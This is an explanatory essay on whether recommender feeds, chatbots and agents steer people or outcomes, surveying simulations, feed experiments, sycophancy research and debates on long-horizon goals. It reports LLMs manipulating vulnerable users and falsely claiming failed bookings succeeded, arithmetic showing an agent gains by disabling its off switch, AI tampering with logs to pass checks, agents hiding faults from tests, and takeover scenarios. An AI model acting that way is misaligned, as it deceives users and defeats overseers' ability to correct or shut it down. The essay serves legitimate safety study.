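A ranker could get more clicks from predictable users. Suppose a user wants politics on half of their visits and sports on the other half, and the ranker can't tell which kind of visit it is. Whatever it shows first, it gets a click half the time. If the user started wanting politics on every visit, it would get a click every time. But predictability isn't enough, since a user who never clicks is perfectly predictable. In their 2022 work on preference shifts, Carroll and colleagues mention two other reasons why some preferences might bring in more engagement. A platform may have more content that suits them, or the people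 who hold them may feel more strongly.

Critics doubt that current algorithms get this far, because changing what someone wants is hard and any benefit could easily be too small to detect next to the benefit of showing people what they already want to click on. Critics also distinguish changing a person's preferences from telling them about something new. A video site that introduces a user to a channel may get many later views from it, but the user may have liked that sort of channel all along. Russell is more cautious in his research than in his lectures. The 2022 paper, which he co-wrote, acknowledges that nobody had yet measured how much recommenders manipulate preferences in practice.

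### What deployed rankers optimize

Most published accounts describe rankers that predict a user's immediate response to each item. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) report in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that Twitter's algorithm in April 2023 predicted ten kinds of engagement with each tweet, such as replying to it or lingering on it for at least two minutes. They also cite a report that TikTok's algorithm in December 2021 predicted how long users would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment on it. X, formerly Twitter, still ranks posts by predicted engagement, but a model based on xAI's Grok now makes the predictions.

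Russell's account is missing a step for a ranker trained on immediate responses, because that training does not reward the ranker for choosing posts that will make users more predictable next month. The later benefit of more predictable users could still influence the ranker through a slower selection process, such as repeated A/B tests. Milli and colleagues note that platforms use such tests to find the algorithms that keep users coming back.

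YouTube has used a method that could supply the missing step. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen et al., 2019) describes a recommender that chose from millions of videos and learned by reinforcement. It credited each recommendation with the user's activity over the next four to ten hours. A system like this could learn to show a video because it makes people want to watch more. But it couldn't learn to change someone's politics over a year to gain views at the end of it, because those views would fall outside the hours it credits.

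Generative recommenders have become more common since then. They produce a recommendation much as a language model produces the next word, instead of scoring every item on a list of candidates. In *OneRec* (2025), Jiaxin Deng and colleagues describe one that the Chinese video app Kuaishou uses. It picks several videos at once for a viewing session, and further training favors the lists that a second model predicts users will like best. Deng and colleagues report that it increased watch time by 1.6%. Because the score covers the whole list, a video can raise it by making the viewer more interested in the next one. X's Grok-based model uses similar technology but scores each post separately, so a post can't raise its score this way. Generating recommendations therefore doesn't by itself lengthen a recommender's horizon, which depends on what the company scores.

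### Simulations in which changing users pays

Two simulations show that a recommender with a long horizon can learn to change its users in the way Russell describes. In both, the researchers designed the simulated users so that changing them would increase the recommender's reward.

In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, a user's preferences are a direction, measured in degrees. The recommender repeatedly offers a selection of items, and the user picks one, usually one that suits their preferences. Those preferences then drift toward ones the user expects to be easier to satisfy, given what the recommender has been offering. All users start near 130 degrees. Crucially, the simulation assumes that users choose less randomly around 80 and 270 degrees than they do nearby. A recommender therefore gets more engagement once it has moved users into one of these two regions.

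Carroll and colleagues trained one recommender to maximize engagement at each step and another to maximize it over the long run. They then asked how much the items that users chose would have appealed to the same people if their preferences had never changed, or if they had changed only as they would under random recommendations:

| Recommender | Engagement | Appeal to users' original preferences | Appeal to preferences after random recommendations |
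|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, but from items that would not have appealed to users at the start. It moved users' preferences far from where they began and gathered them in one region. The myopic recommender moved them in the same direction, but not as far.

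The drift in users' preferences under the myopic recommender is a side effect, because preferences change only after the choice the recommender is scored on. Most of the extra drift under the long-horizon recommender is probably steering. If preferences couldn't change, the long-horizon recommender would have gained little by looking further ahead, and the two recommenders would have behaved much the same.

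The third recommender's score included a penalty for moving users away from either of the two comparison points. It protected users' original preferences well but got about 30% less engagement than the long-horizon recommender without the penalty, and less than the myopic one. A company that judged recommenders only by engagement would not choose it.

A real platform can't observe preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues also tested whether their user model, trained only on simulated users' past choices, could detect the problem. They rated each recommender by adding up the three measures in the table. The unpenalized long-horizon recommender had a true total of about 6.3, which the model estimated as 8.9. The penalized one had a true total of about 16.1, which the model estimated as 14.9. The model ranked them correctly but overestimated the manipulative one. Carroll and colleagues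 acknowledge that they chose a setting in which a long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive to manipulate, and that this may not happen in real settings.

The other simulation is closer to Russell's political example. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Charles Evans, defines a recommender as exploiting *user tampering* if the same learning process would have led it to make different choices if its recommendations had not affected users' later preferences. This definition is a version of the adaptation test, so it also covers a recommender that only tries to avoid changing people.

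Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a Q-learner that recommends 30 articles to each user, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source each time. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on either a centrist or a right-wing one. The researchers assumed that recommending articles from the opposing side makes users more attached to their own side.

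The learner used roughly the first quarter of the session to find out a user's political leaning. It then mostly showed left-wing users right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on. In the second half it showed them left-wing articles, which they were now more likely to click on. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Centrists had no opposing side to react against, so the learner showed them what they already liked.

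This can increase total clicks. Each right-wing article shown to the strongly left-wing user reduces expected clicks by 0.3. Suppose that five such articles raise the chance of a click on a left-wing article from 40% to 60%. The learner loses 1.5 expected clicks and then gains 0.2 on each later left-wing article, so it is ahead after eight of them. A next-click ranker would never show the first right-wing article to a user it had classified as left-wing.

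This learner almost certainly passes the test. Kasirzadeh and Evans infer this from its behavior and did not retrain it without the effect on users, but it is hard to see why else it would keep showing people articles it had learned they disliked. It is less clear how much the result implies for real feeds. The assumption about opposing articles has some support, but *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) points out that large field experiments have found both increases and decreases in polarization when people see more from the other side.

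The incentive to polarize users was also weak. Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the learner with a crude policy that recommended at random for the first third of the session and then kept to whichever source had done best, and the crude policy earned about as many clicks. They find this worrying because the learner still settled on polarizing people each time they retrained it. However, they used a simple form of Q-learning that is guaranteed to find the best policy eventually. They acknowledge that the methods used in industry might settle on a good policy that doesn't manipulate users, even if a manipulative one would do slightly better.

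### What experiments on real feeds measured

Guess and colleagues (2023) ran the largest early experiment, reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, with more than 20,000 users on each of Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. For three months, they replaced some users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones. Those users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes and polarization did not detectably change.

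One explanation is that removing an algorithm doesn't undo what it has already done. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 US users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Switching the algorithm off had no detectable political effect, as on Facebook and Instagram. But switching it on for people who had been using the chronological feed moved their views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. The experiment found no significant effect on which party people supported or how they felt about the other party.

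The algorithm also led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts would still appear if users went back to a chronological feed. This resembles the critics' example of a user who discovers a new channel, except that these users' opinions changed as well. The evidence is not conclusive, since the result for switching the algorithm on comes from only about 1,200 people. Gauthier and colleagues add that people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the survey did not measure.

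Piccardi and colleagues changed the content of feeds more directly. In the summer of 2024, they used a browser extension to rerank the X feeds of some of their 1,256 participants for a week. The extension moved posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility toward the other party either down or up. On a scale from 0 to 100, moving these posts down made people's feelings toward the other party 2.1 degrees warmer, and moving them up made those feelings 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers compare each effect to about three years of change in American society.

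There is also evidence that algorithms select hostile posts without researchers intervening. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues asked 806 Twitter users to judge the first ten tweets in their algorithmic feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The tweets in the algorithmic feed expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility toward the other political side (by 0.24). They also made users feel worse about that side, by 0.17 standard deviations. Users did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm selected. These were reactions to individual tweets, so they don't show that anyone's attitudes changed for long.

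A study of 715 US users' feeds, published in August 2026, suggests that X still behaves similarly. According to 24matins' *X pousse les contenus qui provoquent la colère* (2026), the study found that the algorithm promotes posts that provoke anger and that reactions, especially replies, make such posts more visible. The effect was stronger for Democrats.

### Why the experiments can't show steering

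These experiments provide good evidence that feeds can change people, but much less evidence that a platform gains from the change. When Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile posts up or down, they found no significant effect on time spent on X or on the rates at which people liked and shared posts. Hostile political posts also got no more engagement than moderate ones. The differences between the groups were in the expected direction (for example, people who saw more hostile posts liked 5.5% of posts, against 4.5% in the comparison group), and a larger study might find a real effect. But if a week of growing hostility adds so little engagement, causing it would barely improve a ranker's results over that period. The experiments also measured people's attitudes, feelings and activity, not how predictable their clicks became, so they don't test the central part of Russell's claim.

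These experiments also can't show why an algorithm chose the posts it did. At least three explanations fit the rightward shift in opinion among X users. Conservative posts may have attracted more engagement that summer, making the shift a side effect. The company may have favored such posts, and Gauthier and colleagues note that the effects may depend on the platform owner's preferences. Or the algorithm may have learned that people who come to hold conservative views engage more later. The experiment would have produced the same results in all three cases, because it compared people who had the algorithm with people who didn't and never changed the algorithm.

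*Un estudio publicado en Nature revela que el algoritmo de X impulsa* (Piacente, 2026) reports that the researchers and outside experts regard the shift as a by-product of optimizing for interaction, not as proof of a deliberate conspiracy. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed, which is consistent with this explanation. But an algorithm that also steered people's opinions to increase later engagement would probably choose popular posts too.

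To test for steering, a platform would have to change what its algorithm can learn. For example, it could train one copy of a long-horizon ranker on its real records, and a second on the same records with each user's later behavior replaced by that of a similar user who had seen different posts. The second copy could still learn which posts people like, but not how those posts change them. If both copies chose the same posts, the changes in users would not explain the choice. Outside researchers can't run this test without the platform's help.

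Today's feeds more plausibly steer toward immediate effects, such as anger. If people reply to a post because it makes them angry, a ranker trained to predict replies will choose posts that make people angry. If those posts stopped making people angry, they would get fewer replies, and a retrained ranker would choose others. Anger would then be a means to the reply, as the change in opinion is a means to the click in Case A, and it would take effect within a single step.

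The experiments provide only partial support for this account. When Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile posts up, people reported being 5.1 points angrier on a 0-to-100 scale while using their feeds. The move had no significant effect on the emotions they reported in the survey after the experiment. People may also reply to a hostile post because they agree with it or enjoy an argument, and none of the experiments separates these reasons.

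It is also risky to infer what people feel from what a company selects for. Milli and colleagues found that the algorithmic feed made people report more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety. They had expected it to make people happier and less angry, because a platform that tests whether users return should favor content that makes them feel good.

### Chatbots trained on approval

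Training can similarly reward chatbots for pleasing people in the short term. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and the model began to flatter users and agree with them too readily. The company started to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The model had also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

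Training probably steered toward flattery because it pleased users. If it had not pleased them, it would not have earned better ratings, and training would have favored other replies. This is an inference, because OpenAI made several changes at once and did not isolate the effect of the ratings. OpenAI's choice of which version to release also played a part. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released it after a small A/B test suggested that users liked it.

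A short horizon did not prevent this, because a user can be pleased and give a rating within seconds of a reply. It did exclude effects that came after the rating. If the model encouraged someone to quit their job and they did so a week later, the decision would be a side effect, even though the model had recommended it. OpenAI said in its first account of the incident that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Scoring the model on users' satisfaction a month later would penalize some bad advice, but it would also reward the model for influencing what users thought of the advice by then.

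Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained language models on ratings from simulated users, played by another language model, in tasks such as giving emotional support and making bookings. Some simulated users were vulnerable, meaning that they gave good ratings to replies that encouraged a harmful habit. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them from the conversation and manipulate them, while behaving appropriately with almost everyone else. This is difficult to detect because, at that rate, a tester who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user.

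The models treated the two groups differently, as they would if they were steering toward a change in vulnerable users. But the groups also rewarded different answers. A model that tells someone to go back to a harmful habit may be giving them the answer they already wanted. The model would then be steering toward a good rating, but not necessarily toward a change in the person, and any later harm would be a side effect.

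The booking task provides clearer evidence. When a booking failed, the models learned to tell users that it had succeeded. The false belief earns the good rating, so it is a means. If the user were going to believe in the booking anyway, an honest reply would have earned the same rating, so the lie passes the intention test. It should also pass the adaptation test, because if users checked their bookings before giving a rating, the lie would earn nothing and a retrained model would have no reason to tell it. The missed trip is a side effect, because the user gives the rating before missing it.

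Simulated users may be easier to manipulate than real people, or manipulable in different ways, so the experiment can't show how often deployed chatbots behave like this. To reduce manipulation, Williams and colleagues tried adding more safety training and using another model to filter out harmful replies during training. These measures helped in some tasks, but in others the models learned subtler manipulation that still earned good ratings.

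## Whether entry into the model is what makes a system dangerous

The chatbots in the booking task lied because of what the lie led users to believe. The selling algorithm in the Flash Crash had no model of its own influence, yet it contributed to far greater damage. Researchers disagree about which of these facts should guide the search for dangerous systems. Some look for the point at which a system's influence on the wider world begins to help determine what it does. Others think the speed of a system's effects or the reach of its goals matters more.

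### Blocking one route

The argument that a system becomes dangerous when an outcome enters its model rests on how the system responds to intervention. A side effect normally stops once its cause is gone, but a system that selects actions for an outcome will tend to replace a blocked action with another that leads to the same outcome.

Suppose that an app sends each user one alert a day, and its score is the chance that the user opens the app that night. Two of the three possible alerts keep people up late. For some groups of users, being awake late makes no difference to whether they open the app. For others, it adds 0.25 to the chance:

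| Alert | Keeps users up? | Score if lost sleep adds nothing | Score if lost sleep adds 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message at midnight | Yes | 0.60 | 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60 |
| Reminder at 10:50 p.m. about a late show | Yes | 0.30 | 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.55 |
| News at 7 p.m. | No | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The app sends the midnight message in both cases, and users lose sleep. The company then bans alerts after 11 p.m. If lost sleep adds nothing, the app switches to the evening news and users sleep again. If it adds 0.25, the app switches to the late-show reminder, which follows the rule but still keeps users awake.

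The app was steering only in the second case. Without the extra openings from people who were still up, its midnight message would have scored 0.35, and the app would have sent the evening news all along. The ban took away one means of keeping people up, but the scoring still rewarded doing so. Counting only openings before 11 p.m. would remove that reward. This safeguard would work in both cases, so the company wouldn't need to know which one it faced.

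A side effect can also persist after a ban by coincidence. If the late-show reminder had scored 0.55 for reasons unrelated to sleep, the app would have switched to it in the first case too. The side effect is much more likely to persist when the app is steering toward it, because actions then score higher for keeping people up.

The app can get around the ban without representing sleep. If it tries each permitted alert on a few users and counts the openings, it will find that the reminder gets the most. An app whose world model included sleep could choose the reminder before anyone had received one. So a system doesn't need a world model to get around obstacles, but having one can make it faster and leave people less warning.

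### Resources and freedom from correction

Steering toward an outcome can also give a system a reason to acquire money or computing power, or to disable its off switch. Suppose that an agent earns 1 point per step, and that after each step there is a 10% chance that its operators switch it off. Disabling the switch loses it 2 points. With a horizon of seven steps, the agent can expect 5.2 points if it leaves the switch alone and 5 if it disables it. With a horizon of eight steps, the figures are 5.7 and 6. The advantage of disabling the switch keeps growing with longer horizons.

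Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, warn that if people tell an advanced system to maximize its reward and then at some point withhold the reward, the system has a strong incentive to remove them from the process. Michael Cohen, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, gave a fuller argument on the Center for AI Policy podcast. He assumes an agent that can form theories about the world at least as well as people can, gathers information whenever that is worthwhile, and gives up little by experimenting with its own reward signal. The agent must also consider it possible that controlling the signal would bring it high reward. Cohen argues that if such an agent could take over human infrastructure, it probably would. It would then keep trying to reduce the chance of an interruption, and because that chance never reaches zero, it would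 always have a use for more energy.

These assumptions go far beyond the crossing point. The selling algorithms that hold back shares to protect the price have crossed it, but they can choose only how many shares to sell, so they have no way to disable an off switch. Crossing becomes much more dangerous when a system also has a wide choice of actions and understands what they can do.

### Why crossing may not be the main danger

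In the alert example, the company has time to notice the lost sleep and try a remedy. Some side effects happen too fast for that. The steepest part of the Flash Crash lasted only minutes. When a harm is that fast and also irreversible, it no longer matters whether the system would have looked for another route if someone had intervened. The agent in Cohen's scenario does steer toward an outcome, secure reward, but even there Cohen describes the worst harm, human extinction, as a likely side effect.

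Steering also comes in degrees. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* describes a range from a thermostat, to one that also controls the windows, to a system that keeps a room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, buying research, influencing the owner's culture and building a mining empire. The target temperature stays the same, but the later systems use much more of the world to reach it. Someone who knows only that a system has passed the crossing point therefore knows little about how much harm it could do.

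A system can also model the whole world without using the model against anyone. Cohen's proposed agent, Boxed Myopic AI, works with a person in a sealed room. When the person presses the button to leave, the episode ends before the door unlocks, and only reward received by then counts. A sufficiently intelligent agent would understand how its actions affect the world outside, but those effects would come too late to change its reward. The person may still leave with an idea that causes harm, but the agent would gain nothing from that harm.

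Cohen acknowledges that a boxed agent couldn't interact with the economy at high frequency. A trading algorithm has to send orders while it runs, and a feed has to reach its users, so neither could operate in a sealed room.

A model can become dangerous later even if nothing is using it to pursue a goal now. *LLMs as a planning overhang* argues that a later agent with goals could become capable very quickly by consulting language models that forecast and plan but have no goals, though these language models are not themselves the threat. Cohen makes the related point that imitating human text well may take superhuman ability, even though the resulting text is no more effective than what a person would write. Retraining such a system toward another objective might unlock that ability.

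Finally, a goal that can be reached within an hour may still call for drastic means. Suppose the agent with the off switch has a single task worth 10 points, and a 30% chance of being stopped by its operators before it finishes. Leaving the switch alone is worth 7 points on average. Disabling it still loses the agent 2 points but lets it finish, so that is worth 8. The agent therefore does better by disabling the switch, even though nothing after the task counts. David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, acknowledged on the podcast AXRP (2025) that MONA doesn't rule out bad means within a single step either. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were also working on bounded tasks.

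### The argument that only long-term goals threaten control

In a 2022 essay, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that the danger comes from long-term goals. They define a system's goal as whatever best explains its actions in retrospect, and call a goal long-term if it requires planning on a scale similar to taking over the world. By that standard, choosing stocks to maximize next week's return and writing software to a specification are both short-term goals. Most trading and recommendation systems in use would also have short-term goals, however many people they affect.

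Barak and Edelman argue that people would lose control to AI only under two conditions. Some powerful system must have long-term goals, and in several key fields, only systems with such goals can be powerful. The second condition is needed because people facing a hostile long-term AI will have short-term systems to help them find security flaws, detect misinformation and monitor other AIs.

Barak and Edelman doubt the second condition mainly because the world is hard to predict. Elaborate weather models beat simple ones over a few days, but their advantage shrinks in longer forecasts. Barak and Edelman expect the same of companies and countries, so they think AI will have a greater advantage as an engineer than as a chief executive. They support this with the test scores of people in different professions, though Edelman later agreed that the comparison with chief executives might be the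 weakest part of the essay.

Barak and Edelman also argue that short-term training doesn't normally produce long-term goals. A language model whose goal was to make its own text as predictable as possible could write "blah" over and over. The first few repetitions would be surprising, but after about ten the next one would be easy to predict. GPT-3 didn't do this, because its training rewarded each prediction separately. For the same reason, they dismiss the worry that an AI that writes software would write a faulty test, accept a low reward for it, and get higher rewards later when its code passed.

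This reassurance fails if training or selection rewards delayed effects. Ordinary reinforcement learning did so in the MONA programming experiment, and selection did so in Krueger and colleagues' populations of learners. Barak and Edelman acknowledge in a footnote that short training episodes could accidentally produce long-term goals, but they think avoiding this would be easier than giving a long-term system the right goals.

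Their argument also concerns one particular disaster, the loss of human control over AI. Market crashes and polarizing feeds could still occur if people kept control, and Barak and Edelman agree that short-term systems can carry many risks.

### How correcting a short-term system could lengthen its horizon

A long reply to the essay, headed *Mechanism 1*, describes how developers could create long-term goals while trying to fix a short-term problem. The reply appears to be by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, since Edelman, who posts as benedelman, asked its author whether the scenario was the same as in *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, an earlier post by paulfchristiano.

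Christiano imagines a company that uses an AI to write code. The company could judge the code by reading it and asking the AI to explain its decisions. It could also run the code and see what users report in the first hour. Running the code is usually more informative, but it rewards an AI that tampers with logs or fakes user reports. The company might discover the tampering much later, for example by contacting users directly. It would then label those cases as bad behavior and train on them.

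The AI could learn from this never to tamper, or it could learn to avoid only the tampering that someone will later discover. An AI that learned the second lesson would have to consider events long after the first hour, so the company's attempt to correct it would have lengthened its horizon. Further corrections could lengthen the horizon again, until the only failures left were those that nobody can correct. In 2022, Christiano's "wild" guess was a 40% chance that tampering would become a significant problem if developers kept using roughly the same techniques.

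He adds that selection could have this effect even without training on the bad cases. Suppose, using his proportions, that 95 of 100 systems have short-term goals and tamper whenever it helps them, while five have long-term goals and behave well for now. If each audit removes 90% of the tamperers and none of the others, the share of systems with long-term goals rises from 5% to about 34% after one audit and 84% after two. The audits are an outer loop that makes visible tampering rarer but leaves a more dangerous mix of systems.

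Edelman objected that the scenario requires companies to ignore a problem that hurts them. He compared a tampering AI to a dishonest employee or shoddy accounting, which companies take costly steps to avoid. Another commenter replied that retraining would remove the visible failures, so each company would have little reason to look further, much as overusing antibiotics makes sense for each person who takes them. Edelman agreed that the scenario would be convincing if nearly all the harm fell on other people.

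His objection is therefore strongest when a company's own software breaks. It is weaker for the wide effects of feeds and trading, because polarized users or a less stable market may never hurt the company. Even a company that wants to fix the problem can only train against the tampering it finds.

Christiano also suggested that a system with an arbitrary long-term goal might score well in training to stop training from changing that goal. Edelman found this speculative but plausible. But he thought a system with a suitable short-term goal would usually learn its task better, because it could draw on experience from many episodes instead of having to work out each time why a good score served its purpose. He added that the essay would be wrong about its second condition only if such deception happened nearly every time.

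Someone in the thread also asked how an AI trained only on short tasks could understand long-term planning. The answer was that language models are trained to predict the next word but already have a reasonable understanding of how the world changes over long periods.

### How much short-horizon systems can do

Barak and Edelman favor building powerful systems with short horizons. One commenter liked the idea but saw a weakness in having careful companies build systems up to the longest horizon over which AI currently works well, and no further. A company interested only in profit would do the same, and if that limit keeps rising, so will the horizons of the systems. The commenter suggested choosing a task with a long horizon and trying to solve it with systems trained only over a shorter one. Success would show that the task can be done without long-horizon training.

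The commenter also worried that competition could lead nearly everyone to adopt long-horizon systems even if their advantage were small, perhaps like having 50% more computing power. One reply in the thread was that training gets more expensive and less reliable as horizons grow, so the most economical horizon might stay far too short for planning a takeover.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* asks whether AI systems might fake good behavior in training to gain power later. In it, he suggests that short-horizon systems could do much of the research needed to make AI safer, such as finding bugs, running brief experiments and testing security. People could check this work soon after it was done and judge its long-term effects themselves.

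Carlsmith also argues that short-horizon systems can help with long-term plans. Suppose you want to make a billion dollars legally and ethically by the end of next year but don't know how. An AI proposes one step at a time and optimizes only for your reward for the current proposal. If you can recognize a good step, the AI's best way to earn the reward is to propose steps that lead to the money. You supply the long-term goal, and the AI needs to foresee the future only well enough to satisfy you.

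Like MONA, the plan depends on the overseer's judgment. Carlsmith notes that if the AI can persuade you to reward bad proposals, you will get plans that look good but don't work, which he distinguishes from plans designed to help an AI take over. He also assumes that the AI can't seize control of the reward. Without that assumption, the AI could have a reason to take drastic action for a single reward, like the agent that disables its off switch to finish one task.

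Carlsmith lists several reasons why this may not be enough. Some necessary tasks may be too hard for people to check, and developers may be unable to control which goals their systems acquire. People might easily turn a powerful short-horizon system into a long-horizon one, or find that long-horizon systems work better. He still considers the short-horizon approach quite a bit safer in some cases, but thinks people may well train long-horizon systems anyway.

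Safety concerns can favor longer horizons. Carlsmith points out that a company wants its chatbot to refuse to help build a bomb even if the bomb won't go off for ten years. A system that ignored everything after the conversation would have no reason of its own to refuse. Its training can still reward refusals immediately, but the people who design the rewards have to consider the later harm.

### Longer tasks and longer goals

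The limit that worried the commenter has risen quickly. METR measures a model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 3.5 minutes and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 214 minutes. METR calculated that the time horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, though a correction in March lowered recent models' values by up to 20%. In May 2026, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

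METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current set of tasks, and in a June post on GPT-5.6 Sol it said its figures were not robust. The measurements show a steep rise up to about two working days, but they can't show how much further newer models have gone. They also describe tasks that a model fails half the time.

A model's goals can have a much shorter or longer horizon than the tasks it completes. A model could write a program that would take a person 16 hours, with a goal that depends on nothing after the tests pass. By Barak and Edelman's definition, that goal is still short-term. If a model instead wrote a business plan in a minute and was rewarded a year later based on the company's profits, its goal would have a long horizon.

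Longer tasks may still lead to longer horizons in training. If the only reward comes when a 16-hour task is complete, training credits every earlier step for what happens up to the end of the task. But developers may not need to train this way. *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI* includes a comment suggesting that developers will teach systems to reason on tasks with quick feedback, then apply the same skill to tasks with much slower feedback. A model's time horizon could then grow even if the period covered by its training rewards stayed the same.

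The most capable agents can carry out many connected steps, so they no longer resemble the next-click ranker. METR's figures don't show whether these agents optimize for anything that happens after the task ends. A researcher could test this by giving an agent a way to influence later events that lowers its score on the current task, and seeing whether the agent uses it.

### Regulating long-term planners

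Cohen and colleagues want to regulate systems by the horizon of their goals. Their rule would apply to *long-term planning agents*, which they define as algorithms designed to produce plans and to prefer whichever plan they expect to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. It would bar developers from building sufficiently capable ones and have governments strictly control the resources needed to build them. Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that some long-term planning agents could be harmless or even wonderful, but that nobody yet knows how to ensure that. He accepts that the ban would stop some safe systems, and he would relax it as the science improves.

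The rule targets the systems in Cohen's argument about reward and would not cover most short-horizon optimizers. It wouldn't have applied to the algorithm in the Flash Crash, which didn't compare plans and was far from capable of escaping human control. It could also miss a system that develops a long horizon without anyone designing it to, such as a recommender that comes to follow a long-term plan through repeated retraining.

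*Position* (2025) proposes regulating AI agents by how long a sequence of actions they carry out autonomously, instead of by the computing power used to train them. Regulators could observe this length more easily than an agent's goal. But a limit on it would restrict an agent that takes a thousand steps to complete a harmless task ending today, and would not restrict a recommender that chooses a single video for its effect on viewing next month.

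Cohen and colleagues favor a ban partly because they don't think tests would reveal the danger. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary by the Berkeley research center where Cohen worked, explains that a realistic test of whether a system would escape human control has to give it a chance to escape. Developers could use a simulation instead, but Cohen argues that an advanced agent might recognize the simulation and behave well until its release. If so, developers couldn't infer that such an agent was safe from years of successful tests on agents that didn't recognize the simulation.

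Entry into the model is especially important when a system models the test itself. A selling algorithm that would crash a real market will also crash a realistic simulated one if it has no model of its overseers, so engineers can find the fault before anyone loses money. But an agent that understands the test, and has a goal that depends on passing it, can hide such a fault until the test is over.
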